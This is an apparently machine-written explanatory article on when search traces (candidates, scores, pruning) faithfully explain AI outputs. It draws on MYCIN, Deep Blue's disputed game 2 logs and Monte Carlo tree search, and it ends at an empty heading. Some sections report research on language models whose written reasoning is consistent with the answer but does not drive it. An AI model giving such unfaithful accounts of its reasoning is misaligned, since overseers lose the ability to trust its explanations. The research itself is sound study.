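# Search traces as explanations of AI outputs: when a record of candidates, scores and pruning is faithful

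## What a search trace is and what makes an explanation faithful

Many computer programs find an answer by search. They produce several candidate answers, score each one, discard the weak ones and return one of the rest. Chess programs pick moves this way, and so do some systems built on language models, which are programs trained to continue text. A program can keep a record of its search, called a *search trace*, that lists the candidates, their scores, and which ones it kept or discarded.

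A search trace shows the options, their scores and the winner. This record can be accurate in every line and look like an explanation, yet have played no part in producing the answer. Models write some records while working towards an answer, and people assemble others afterwards. A developer looking for a fault, or a person contesting a decision, needs to know which kind they have.

### Search and the record it leaves

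A search needs a generator, which produces possible solutions called *candidates*, and a test for recognising a good one. Because real generators don't reliably produce the right answer on the first try, the program produces many candidates, and a *scorer*, which is a function or model, assigns a value to each. *Pruning* means dropping a candidate so that the program does not develop it further. A *selection rule*, such as "return the highest-scoring candidate", then determines the output from the candidates and their scores.

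Whether pruning can change the result of a search depends on the method. Alpha–beta pruning, a standard method in game-playing programs, cuts off only moves that cannot change the final choice. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each level, so it can discard the beginning of the best answer.

A search over pieces of text has the same parts. *LiTS* (Li and Tao, 2026), a software framework for tree search with language models, has separate components for proposing the next step, working out the resulting state, and scoring it. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some systems train a separate evaluator to produce the scores, some use the language model that wrote the candidates to grade them as well, and some combine several signals. AlphaLLM, one of the surveyed systems, computes the value of a candidate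 as β₁V + β₂R₁ + β₃R₂, where V estimates how promising the partial solution is, R₁ rewards the quality of the step, R₂ rewards the final outcome, and the β's are weights. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning itself as a kind of search, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results of earlier steps.

A very small trace is enough for most purposes. For example, a program considers three candidates, drops any that score below 0.5, and returns the highest-scoring one that remains.

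| Candidate | Score | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | Kept, then returned as the output |
| B | 0.58 | Kept, not returned |
| C | 0.31 | Dropped (below 0.5) |

### Where the record comes from

The table above could have come about in three ways, and on the page nobody could tell them apart.

If a program wrote each row as it computed the score, the table is a *recorded trace*. Barring a bug in the logging, the 0.62 in the table is the score the program compared with 0.58.

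A language model might instead have written the rows as text before naming A, which would make them a *generated trace*. The rows would then be part of the model's output, and the number 0.62 need not match any quantity the model computed internally. The text can still affect the answer, because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, but we have to find out how much in each case.

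A person or program might instead have assembled the table after the answer existed, which makes it a *reconstructed trace*. *TsuGO* (2026), a study of language models on Go problems about whether a group of stones lives or dies, builds traces of this kind. It parses a model's reasoning text into a tree whose root is the board, whose branches are the moves the model proposed or simulated, and whose end points are labelled win, lose or undetermined. When only a summary of a closed model's reasoning is available, the tree describes that summary, which *TsuGO* states is not a complete account of the computation. Any gap between the text and the computation carries over to the tree, which also depends on what the parser counts as a candidate.

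Reconstruction can also start from a recorded trace. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn the log of an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, into a structured report and a short narrative. A fixed procedure rejects any claim that a requirement has been met unless the claim points to a place in the log. They call the result "trace-faithful", which means faithful to the log. This is valuable, but narrower than faithfulness to the process behind the log. Part of the report is also inferred, because the framework uses the agent's next action to judge whether the agent treated a requirement as settled at a given step.

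The phrase *post hoc*, Latin for "after this", blurs these differences. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as post hoc if it comes later than the event it explains. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call an explanation post hoc if a method produces it after the model's prediction, and "built-in" if it arises together with the prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses the phrase for information we can get from a model other than an account of how it works. Someone who opens a recorded trace the next morning is reading it post hoc, although the program wrote every line during the run. A reconstructed trace is post hoc because it was made after the run. This sense is more worrying, since whoever made the trace could already see the answer and may have fitted the trace to it.

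### Faithfulness and plausibility

Judging an explanation usually starts with the distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws between plausibility and faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it represents the process that produced the output. Lyu and colleagues show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A copy of all of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If users were asked which features they would rely on themselves, and their answer was returned to them as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

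Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because it can lead the judge to trust a process that did not occur.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who could see whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Users' performance with the explanation is not a valid measure either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation,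 and their results would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. The same paper warns that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. This also applies to a program whose search is visible.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it describes and loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. A yes-or-no standard would then reject every method. They would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

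They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and the field has not settled it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one answer for explanations that assign relevance scores. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated set of *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to one part of a process made to see what else changes. *SIFT* (2026) keeps a yes-or-no definition, under which reasoning text is faithful if the computation it describes caused the answer, but adds that nobody can observe this directly and that detectors can only estimate it. The graded view seems to fit search traces better, because a trace can record the final comparison exactly without recording where the scores came from.

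Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, later concluded that even this account was incomplete. They looked at text classifiers with two parts: a selector that picks out some words, and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. For example, a reviewer might find a film about the history of Iran interesting and be disappointed only that it was short. If the word "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, the selector can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass along only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same classification. The explanation accurately shows what the predictor received, but a reader will assume that the selector picked out the important words before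 the review was classified.

The example is invented, but the paper also tested trained systems. A second classifier predicted the system's decision from only the positions the selector had marked, without the words. On film reviews with two classes, where chance gives 50%, it reached 69% accuracy for one well-known design and 54% for another. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the pattern of marked positions, not that the predictor did use it.

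They argue that people read an explanation as they read human behaviour, and attribute intentions to it. They call an explanation "aligned" when the system's behaviour also fits those intentions. A table of candidates and scores strongly suggests to readers that the system weighed the options before choosing, but a scorer that had in effect already picked A, and then marked B and C down, could produce exactly the same table.

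### Consistency and dependence

Two conditions make the question precise enough to test. Let T be the trace, R the selection rule and y the output.

*Consistency with the trace* means that y = R(T), that is, the output is the one that the trace and its selection rule imply. In the small table, R(T) is A, so the output is consistent with the trace if the program returned A.

*Dependence on the trace* means that if we apply an edit e to the trace T and let the process continue from the edited version, the new output is R(e(T)), the output that the selection rule implies for the edited trace. If this holds for every edit, including one that changes nothing, then y = R(T), so the process is also consistent.

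A trace can be consistent with the output without being faithful. For example, a program might always return the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet, while a separate routine computes real scores and writes them into the table. If the program returns A and the table also implies A, consistency is perfect. But the scores had no influence on the output, so raising B's score to 0.70 would still leave A as the output.

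In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) created the same situation in a small experiment. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sums in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. Each example had a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. The experiment has no competing candidates, but the same reasoning applies. A model that has learned from error-free examples could compute the answer from the intermediate step, ignore the step and use the original problem, or mix the two. All three methods give the same consistent output on error-free chains, so the only way to tell them apart is to replace the 18 with another number and check whether the answer changes to match.

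When the researchers altered an intermediate step, models trained on clean data followed the change. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference in training for the simpler rule, since getting the answer from the intermediate step takes one operation and getting it from the original problem takes two. As they corrupted more of the intermediate steps in the training data, the models kept following the written step up to a threshold, beyond which changing the step barely affected the answer. So a chain can be consistent with an answer that doesn't depend on it. The model's training determines whether the answer depends on the chain, and we can't tell from consistency alone.

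Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reach the same conclusion for driving systems that write out their reasoning before they steer. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the text, a faithful system should produce a path that turns right, and the camera image should not restore the original plan. They prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a faithful system must have consistent traces. They also note that consistent traces don't guarantee faithfulness, because a system can write consistent reasoning but compute its steering without using the text.

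Consistency is still worth checking, because the check takes little effort and models often fail it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) requires both that the reasoning lead coherently to the answer and that inserting contrary reasoning have some effect. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they lacked coherence. The paper's test of influence is looser than dependence as defined here, because it counts any change of position in the reasoning or the answer as an effect, while dependence requires the particular output that the selection rule implies.

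### How a true record can fail to explain

Even if every line of a trace is accurate, the trace can fail as an explanation because the output does not depend on it, it gives scores without reasons, it leaves out causes, or it is too large or too detailed for the question.

The alphabetical program fails because its output does not depend on the table. Real systems can fail in the same way, since a model may hold information that it does not use. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words even though neither was relevant to the task. A log of such information would be accurate but would not explain the model's output.

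A trace that gives scores without reasons has a different problem. Suppose the program returned A because 0.62 is more than 0.58. The output may depend entirely on those scores, but they don't show the reader what A had that B lacked. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which studies how to choose among a language model's answers to questions about cause and effect, contains scores both with and without reasons. In its comparisons, a scorer records only a candidate's index and score. The paper also illustrates a score made of six separate checks, on which a valid answer gets 6 and an invalid one gets 3. The breakdown shows that the invalid answer lost three points because its proposed set of variables failed the validity check, its result was different when recomputed, and its final answer did not agree. If a neural network decides some of the checks, though, the breakdown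 doesn't explain why those checks passed or failed.

Omitted causes are harder to notice, because nothing in the record marks the gap. The small table does not show why the program generated A, B and C but never a candidate D, or who chose 0.5 as the cut-off. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a practical example. An agent's tool history may show that it sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. Such a log can contain everything needed for debugging and still be of no use to the person whose account changed.

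A trace can also omit chance as a cause. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes an artificial agent with four steps, each of which yields 0 or 1. A retrieval step fetches a value, and a later tool call copies that value nine times in ten and flips it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. When the tool call flips the value, the retrieval's direct effect on the average cancels its effect through the tool call, so the average is one half whatever the retrieval fetched. If the retrieval is altered while the chance event is held fixed, the outcome stays the same and the step appears to have no effect. Mahale concludes that a log must preserve the random draws, or a later reader cannot tell effects that cancel from no effect.

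The other two steps in that agent have no path to the outcome, but a complete log would list them in the same format as the steps that do. In a realistic run, the record becomes too large or too detailed to be useful for answering questions. Chess programs of the 1970s grew trees of up to a million branches, and Vineis and colleagues built their framework because agent logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect. Much of a complete record is also irrelevant to the question being asked. Drawing on research into how people explain things to one another, Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Answering "Why A rather than B?" takes two rows of the small table, and answering "Why not C?" takes one row and the cut-off, so a million more rows would not help with either question. Keeping everything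 can also be unsafe, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose private messages and credentials to people who have no need to see them.

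## Exact records from hand-written programs: MYCIN and Deep Blue

A trace is easiest to trust when people wrote the program's rules by hand, because a reader can understand each recorded step. The medical program MYCIN and the chess machine Deep Blue both kept such traces, but people argued for years about how much they explained.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule, in plain English, is that if the organism is gram-positive (a result of a laboratory staining test), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

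MYCIN used *backward chaining*, which means starting from the question and working back to the facts. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about identity and tried them in turn. For each fact a rule needed, MYCIN either looked for other rules that could establish it or asked the doctor.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a second rule supported the same organism with 0.4, MYCIN combined the two as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. Several organisms could gain support this way, so a consultation left a set of candidates, a score for each, and the rules that produced the scores.

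When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. If the question was whether the organism grew in chains, MYCIN printed the streptococcus rule, showed that it had already established the organism's stain and shape, and stated the conclusion that would follow if the last condition held. Typing WHY again showed the rule or goal one level up that needed that conclusion. Typing HOW showed the rules and facts that had produced a conclusion.

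Both commands showed rules the program had actually used. Changing the 0.7 to 0.3 would change both the advice and the explanation, because they came from the same stored rule.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the rules left out much of what the students needed. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without this explanation, so nobody had put it in the rule, and replaying the rule could not reveal it. But someone who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for example when an infection threatens a child's life and no other drug will work.

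Clancey's other example is a meningitis rule that checked whether the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. The order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN worked through the conditions as written, so putting age first stopped it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule's author had used common knowledge about children to order the conditions, but the printed rule showed only the conditions in sequence, not the reason for their order.

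MYCIN's replies are still faithful to the run. The reasons Clancey found missing from them belong to an earlier step, when a person wrote the rule.

William Swartout addressed this by saving those reasons while the program was being written. His system XPLAIN, also from 1983, generated an advisory program for digitalis, a heart drug, from a model of the medical causes and a set of general treatment principles. It recorded how it derived each part of the program. When the program lowered a dose because a patient's blood calcium was high, XPLAIN could trace that step to the medical fact that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. This record is also a trace, but of how the program was built. It ends at facts and principles that the designers supplied without further justification, and it isn't available for programs already written by hand.

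In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson wrote that traces mostly suited the engineers who maintained a system. They thought a good explanation for a user often has to reorganise the line of reasoning and add information that the program never used. Their system, REX, therefore treated explanation as a separate problem with its own knowledge. One of its subjects was damage to concrete dams. An engineer who wants to know what is wrong with a dam may find such an explanation useful, since good evidence for the conclusion helps whether or not the program relied on it. But someone deciding whether to trust the program with the next dam needs the program's own reasoning, because a rebuilt explanation can hide a faulty step behind a sound argument.

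### Scores that are only bounds

A chess program has to leave most possibilities unexamined, a difficulty that MYCIN mostly avoided. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Its builders described it in the paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). During the match, it averaged 126 million positions per second in searches of more than a minute. Even at that speed, it depended on alpha–beta search to skip moves that could not affect its choice.

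Suppose the program has found that one move, A, is worth 0.8 of a pawn after the opponent's best reply. It then examines another move, B, and finds a reply that leaves B worth only 0.3. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 0.3, which is less than A. The program therefore skips the other replies to B.

| Reply to move B | Value for the program | Did the search examine it? |
|---|---|---|
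| First | 0.3 | Yes |
| Second | −5.0 | No |
| Third | 0.6 | No |

The true value of B is the lowest figure in the table, −5.0, or about the loss of a rook. The search has established only that B is worth at most 0.3, which is enough to choose A correctly. But a reader who finds "B: 0.3" in a log would wrongly conclude that B was half a pawn worse than A. The order of the rejected moves can also mislead. The search of a third move, C, might stop at 0.1 when C is really worth 0.1, which would make C far better than B despite its lower logged score.

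Deep Blue relied on bounds even more heavily than this example suggests. Its chips used a "null-window" search, which establishes only whether a position scores above or below a given value. To get an exact score, the computer controlling the chips had to narrow the value down with a series of these searches.

*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) reproduces several entries from the log that IBM later published. The entry for Deep Blue's tenth move in game 1, when it played Black, ends as follows, with depth in plies (single moves by one side) and scores in hundredths of a pawn.

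| Depth | Leading move and score | Seconds so far |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | e5, 13 | 5 |
| 9 | e5, 11; then h6, 19 | 34 |
| 10 | h6, 7 | 102 |
| 11 | h6, 4; time ran out | 170 |

Deep Blue played h6. Black had 40 legal moves, but these lines give scores for only two of them. Rows of hash marks in the original seem to count the others without scoring them. At depth 9, h6 replaced e5 because 19 was higher than 11. That makes sense only if higher scores were better for Black, but Silver reads the final 4 as a tiny advantage for White.

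### The disputed moves in game 2

Kasparov won the first game. In the second he played Black, and by move 36 Deep Blue had left him little room. The Independent reported that the grandmasters watching expected 36.Qb6, a queen move attacking Black's weak pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 and followed with 37.Be4, which put a bishop on the square Black's pawn needed. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) quotes the grandmaster John Nunn, who thought that taking the pawns would have given Kasparov real counterplay and that most computers of the time would have taken them.

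Kasparov thought so too. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, reports that after game 3 he suggested people might have been making moves for the machine. He couldn't understand how a computer that found Be4 could have missed a draw at the end of the same game. He had missed the draw himself and resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat, who were computer scientists, saw nothing strange in this, because Deep Blue could search deeply enough to see the consequences of Be4 but not quite deeply enough to find the draw.

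They also record what happened during the search. Deep Blue's first choice was Qb6, but the move "failed low", meaning that its score in a deeper search fell below the expected range. The main line changed several times, and the machine searched for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three. The time-control rules in the team's paper would produce a long search like this. Deep Blue went past its normal limit if its best move had dropped by 15 hundredths of a pawn or more since the previous depth, or if a possible drop was still unresolved. It then continued until it resolved the problem or reached a "panic" limit of about a third of its remaining time.

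It is less clear which of the two moves took the long think. Schaeffer and Plaat say the 15 minutes were spent on 37.Be4. In a forum post, *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) reads the published logs as showing almost seven minutes on 36.axb5, but adds that he may not have understood them. The queen could have gone to b6 on either move, so the mention of Qb6 doesn't resolve the question. The team's paper reports that Deep Blue reached its panic limit only once in the match but does not name the move.

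The clock gives a rough check. The log entry for move 26 shows 85 minutes and 39 seconds left for 14 moves. If Deep Blue kept spending about four minutes a move, as it did on move 26, it had roughly 50 minutes left at move 36 and a panic limit of 16 or 17 minutes. A 15-minute think would come close to that limit, unlike a seven-minute one. Both figures could be right, since Mader gives no time for move 37, but a time read from the log deserves more weight than a spectator's round number. Either way, a falling score explains a long think without any human help.

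### Whether the log is authentic

Kasparov asked for a printout of the logs, especially for game 2. IBM officials agreed to leave a copy with a neutral party, but then said they would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public, according to the news report *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*. IBM published them in 2000, after retiring the machine. A reader comment under Silver's 2015 article, posted in the name of Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had worked with the team, attributes the delay to indifference and says IBM gave Benjamin copies in 1997.

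Another reader there quotes Benjamin as saying that every move appears in the logs as the machine's main line just before the machine played it. The reader objects that IBM could have added those lines afterwards. The objection is logically correct, because anyone preparing a false log would make sure it was consistent with the moves.

Checking for consistency can still expose an honest mistake, because a person had to make Deep Blue's moves on the board. Newborn (2011) recounts in *Beyond Deep Blue* that in game 2 of the 1996 match, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders, misread the screen and captured with the wrong pawn. His colleague Murray Campbell noticed, and the players went back to the correct position.

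Some people tried to settle the matter with other chess programs. Mader estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions on move 36. He let two commercial programs, Fritz 9 and Deep Shredder 9, examine more than that, and both chose Qb6, though Fritz's score for Qb6 fell from 1.84 pawns after one second to 1.04 after two hours. Nine years later Silver found that the leading programs all chose 36.axb5, although one of them, Komodo 8, also rated Qb6 as strong if White followed it with Be4. Silver's result shows that a program can find axb5 unaided, which removes much of the reason for suspicion, but neither experiment can show who or what chose the move in 1997.

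Newborn writes that Kasparov's concerns "were never substantiated", and everything known about the long think fits an ordinary search, so the log is probably genuine. IBM could have made the case much stronger by leaving the copy with a neutral party during the match, because nobody could then have suspected IBM of editing the text over the next three years.

### What the log shows of the search

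Even a genuine log of Deep Blue is a summary. It gives a few lines about a three-minute search, which at the average speed covers more than 20 billion positions. The main computers handled the upper part of the search and left the last few plies to the chips. The team could not measure the depth of the combined search directly, so they estimated it by simulating the chips. Campbell and colleagues did this for the position before 37.Be4, using a smaller version of the machine. They estimated that at a nominal depth of 12 plies, some lines reached between 29 and 39 plies, so a reader relying on the nominal depth would badly underestimate how far ahead the program searched.

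Rerunning the search would not necessarily fill in the missing detail. Small timing differences changed which processor did which job, so the same position could lead to a different search, and the builders complained that this made faults harder to find. The forum poster sje, who was sure that nobody had cheated, still wrote in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* that IBM should have produced "decently designed log files".

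Deep Blue didn't always play the move with the highest search score. In the opening, it gave a bonus to moves that grandmasters had often played, so a move with a 10-point bonus could be chosen even if its search score was up to 10 points lower. If one move's bonus was much larger than the rest, Deep Blue could play that move without searching.

One of the moves may also have resulted from a bug. On move 44 of game 1, in a lost position, Deep Blue moved its rook to d1 for no obvious purpose. A user comment on the chess site page *Deep Blue (Computer)* quotes Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, in which Campbell says the program failed to select a move and fell back on a random one. He adds that the team had seen the fault once before and repaired it the next day. In Silver's account, Kasparov took the rook move for a sign of superior intelligence, and this contributed to his mistake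 in game 2. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, gives the same account but qualifies it with "allegedly".

Campbell was in a position to know, but he was recalling it many years later, and the log entry for that move would be better evidence. If he is right, the entry should differ from the others, and Benjamin's remark that every move appeared as the main line needs an exception. Any explanation that Deep Blue chose the rook move for its chess merits would also be false, however well it fits the position.

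### Why the evaluation favoured a move

A score in the log comes from a position several moves ahead, at the end of the line that Deep Blue expected. The machine computed it by adding up values for the patterns it recognised there, out of about 8,000. The log prints only the total, so to find out why one line scored higher than another, someone would have to break down both totals pattern by pattern. A move like Qb6, which the search dropped once its score fell too low, may have no exact total to break down without a further search.

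The team's paper shows some of what such a breakdown would contain. One table holds values for rooks on each column of the board, with 192 entries for each side. The values depend on factors such as whether an enemy pawn stands on the column and how many rooks are there. A pawn normally blocks the rook behind it, but if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open column. Campbell and colleagues call this feature "of critical importance" in game 2 but don't say which move it decided. The position before move 36 fits the description well, since White had two rooks lined up behind a pawn that could capture on b5.

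That comes much closer to a reason than a bare total does, but it still has Clancey's problem, because the table contains the value "about half" without explaining why half is right. The team set most of the values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. When they used an automatic method to check the values for pawns sheltering the king, they found that their settings were systematically too low, and they raised them before the 1997 match. A complete breakdown of a 1996 score would have reported the old settings accurately without showing that they were wrong.

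## Explaining Monte Carlo tree search from its saved tree

Deep Blue's log summarized billions of positions in a few lines, and many of its scores were only bounds. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can leave a much fuller record. The Go program AlphaGo used it, as do many route planners and some systems that search over language model outputs. MCTS builds a tree of possible futures in memory and stores how often it tried each option and that option's average result. Saving the tree preserves a trace of the decision, and since 2020 several research groups have tried to turn such trees into explanations that ordinary users can follow.

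### How the search works

MCTS judges an option by trying it many times. Each trial has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, at each point taking the option that scores highest on a formula.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulation: it plays on from there, usually with random moves, until the game or task ends.
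4. Backing up: it returns along the path, adding one to the visit count of each option it took and updating that option's average result.

Researchers also call the whole trial a simulation, and the word has that meaning from here on.

The usual selection formula, UCT, gives a bonus to rarely tried options. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) writes it as Q(a) + c√(ln N / (1 + n(a))). Here Q(a) is the average result of option a, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the total visits to all options at that point, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. The table shows an invented example after 100 simulations, with c = 0.5 and results between 0 (loss) and 1 (win).

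| Option | Visits | Average result | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.687 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.724 |

C has the worst average, but the next simulation goes to it because it has the fewest visits. If that simulation ends in a win, C's average rises to 0.45. A single visit therefore doesn't indicate that an option is good, although good options collect more visits in the long run.

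When time runs out, the program returns either the option with the most visits or the one with the highest average. Both rules give A here, but under the most-visits rule, the averages affect the output only by steering later simulations. The program would therefore still return A if someone changed A's average to 0.20 in the finished tree. The same change halfway through the search would have sent most of the later visits to other options.

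The most-visited move is not always the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) describe a game-playing program they built that explains its moves with text templates. In one game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning over one that was 0.02% better, because the chosen move had more visits.

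In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), the program chose a move with a win estimate of 54.91%, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest being 100%. It had run 4,671 simulations across 221 possible moves, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, so the 100% estimate probably came from a few lucky simulations. The generated text still describes 89 of the moves as highly likely wins. It attributes the choice to another statistic, AMAF, which also credits a move with simulations in which it was played later. A user who saw only the win estimates would think the program had blundered.

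The tree also stores totals but not the order of the trials. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) points out that the search can neglect an option for a long time because another one was luckier in its first few trials. C's ten visits could mean that C is a poor option or that it lost twice at the start, and the saved totals might look the same in both cases. Two runs on the same problem can even build different trees and reach different decisions, so an account of one tree explains only one run.

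### When a network has mostly settled the choice

AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, replaces the random playout with a neural network's estimate of who will win from a given position. The network also gives each move a probability, called the *prior*. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the program's selection formula as Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + n(a)), where P(a) is the prior.

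Suppose that the prior is 0.95 for move A and 0.05 for move B, and that the network rates every position after A as even, with a value of 0. After n visits to A and none to B, the formula gives c × 0.95√n / (1 + n) for A and c × 0.05√n for B. B's score is higher only when n is more than 18. If the program breaks the opening tie in A's favour, the first 18 simulations all go to A, even if B wins the game immediately. After 16 simulations, the saved tree would show 16 visits for A and none for B. Those counts would be correct, but they would reflect only the network's prior from before the search.

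The prior influences the visit counts less as the number of simulations, N, grows. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* proves that the counts track a compromise between choosing high-valued moves and staying close to the prior, and that the prior's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Even so, a strong line that the search finds late may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it.

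AlphaGo Zero's results show how much the network and the search each contributed. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without any search, its Elo rating was 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, its rating was 5,185. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so search made a very large difference. But the network alone was already close to AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that used search to beat the European champion and was rated 3,144.

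Chess programs show a similar mixture. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using only the program Leela's move probabilities earned ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a smaller program's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 of those points.

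These ratings are averages over many games, so they can't show what decided a particular move. The saved tree helps a little because it contains the priors. If the program played a move that the network had ranked third, the search must have changed the choice. If it played the move ranked first, the search may have been important in ruling out the alternatives, or it may have made no difference. Rerunning the search with equal priors would help distinguish these cases.

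The saved tree does not explain the prior. The network was trained to match the visit counts of searches in millions of earlier games, and the training data included the position, the search probabilities and the winner, but not the trees. During play, AlphaGo Zero keeps only the part of the tree below the move it has just made. The search records for rejected moves, which people are most likely to ask about, are lost unless someone saves the tree first. Because the next search reuses the part that was kept, its counts can include simulations from before the opponent replied.

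Readers also need to know which version of the algorithm made a tree. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes a faster variant that allocates simulations according to the prior alone and computes its final policy afterwards by combining the prior with the values it found. In the paper's small example, going left is worth 1 and going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. With an even prior, left and right each get 501 simulations, which is a tie under the most-visits rule, yet the final policy goes right with a probability of 98.4%.

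### The case for keeping the whole tree

Baier and Kaisers had already proposed explainable search as a research programme of its own in *Explainable Search*. They argue that an agent that acts without searching has learned that one action is better than another, but the reasons were lost during training. An agent that searches considers possible futures when it decides, so an explainer can keep the entire tree and use it. One of their examples is a rescue robot in a partly collapsed building. Its supervisor wouldn't learn much from hearing that going left gives an 11% higher chance of clearing the first floor, and would want to know what could happen next and which outcomes the robot had compared.

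They also said that handing over the tree would not be enough. A tree with thousands of nodes is hard to debug even for the person who designed the search, and it leaves out what the evaluating network has learned, so they want explanations that cover the search and the network together. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024), which proposes ways to shrink trees using information theory, likewise claims only that the tree contains "much of the reasoning".

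The best reason for a move may also be missing from the tree because the search never explored it. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the program suggests such a timid move when the student could capture the enemy queen. The capture may lead to such a bad exchange that a well-informed search never spent any time on it.

Their own tools cut the tree down to a few relevant moves and then summarise what lies below each one. For Connect Four, they show which lines of four discs become more or less likely after a move, measured by the share of simulations that reached them. Beginners can understand this, but the shares reflect where the search went and are not neutral forecasts, because MCTS runs more simulations on moves that look good. The program also chose its move using visits and results, not by comparing lines of four. The tools use those lines to put the search in terms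 people can understand.

People seem to prefer explanations based on features of the board to those based on tree statistics. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people, most of them AI experts, to rate explanations of MCTS moves in a block puzzle. On a five-point scale for usefulness, explanations based on board features averaged 3.79, and those based on tree statistics averaged 2.47. A deliberately misleading explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one, scored 3.45, well above the true statistics. The researchers suspect that its length made it seem complete and distracted people from checking it.

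### Checking a user's question against the tree

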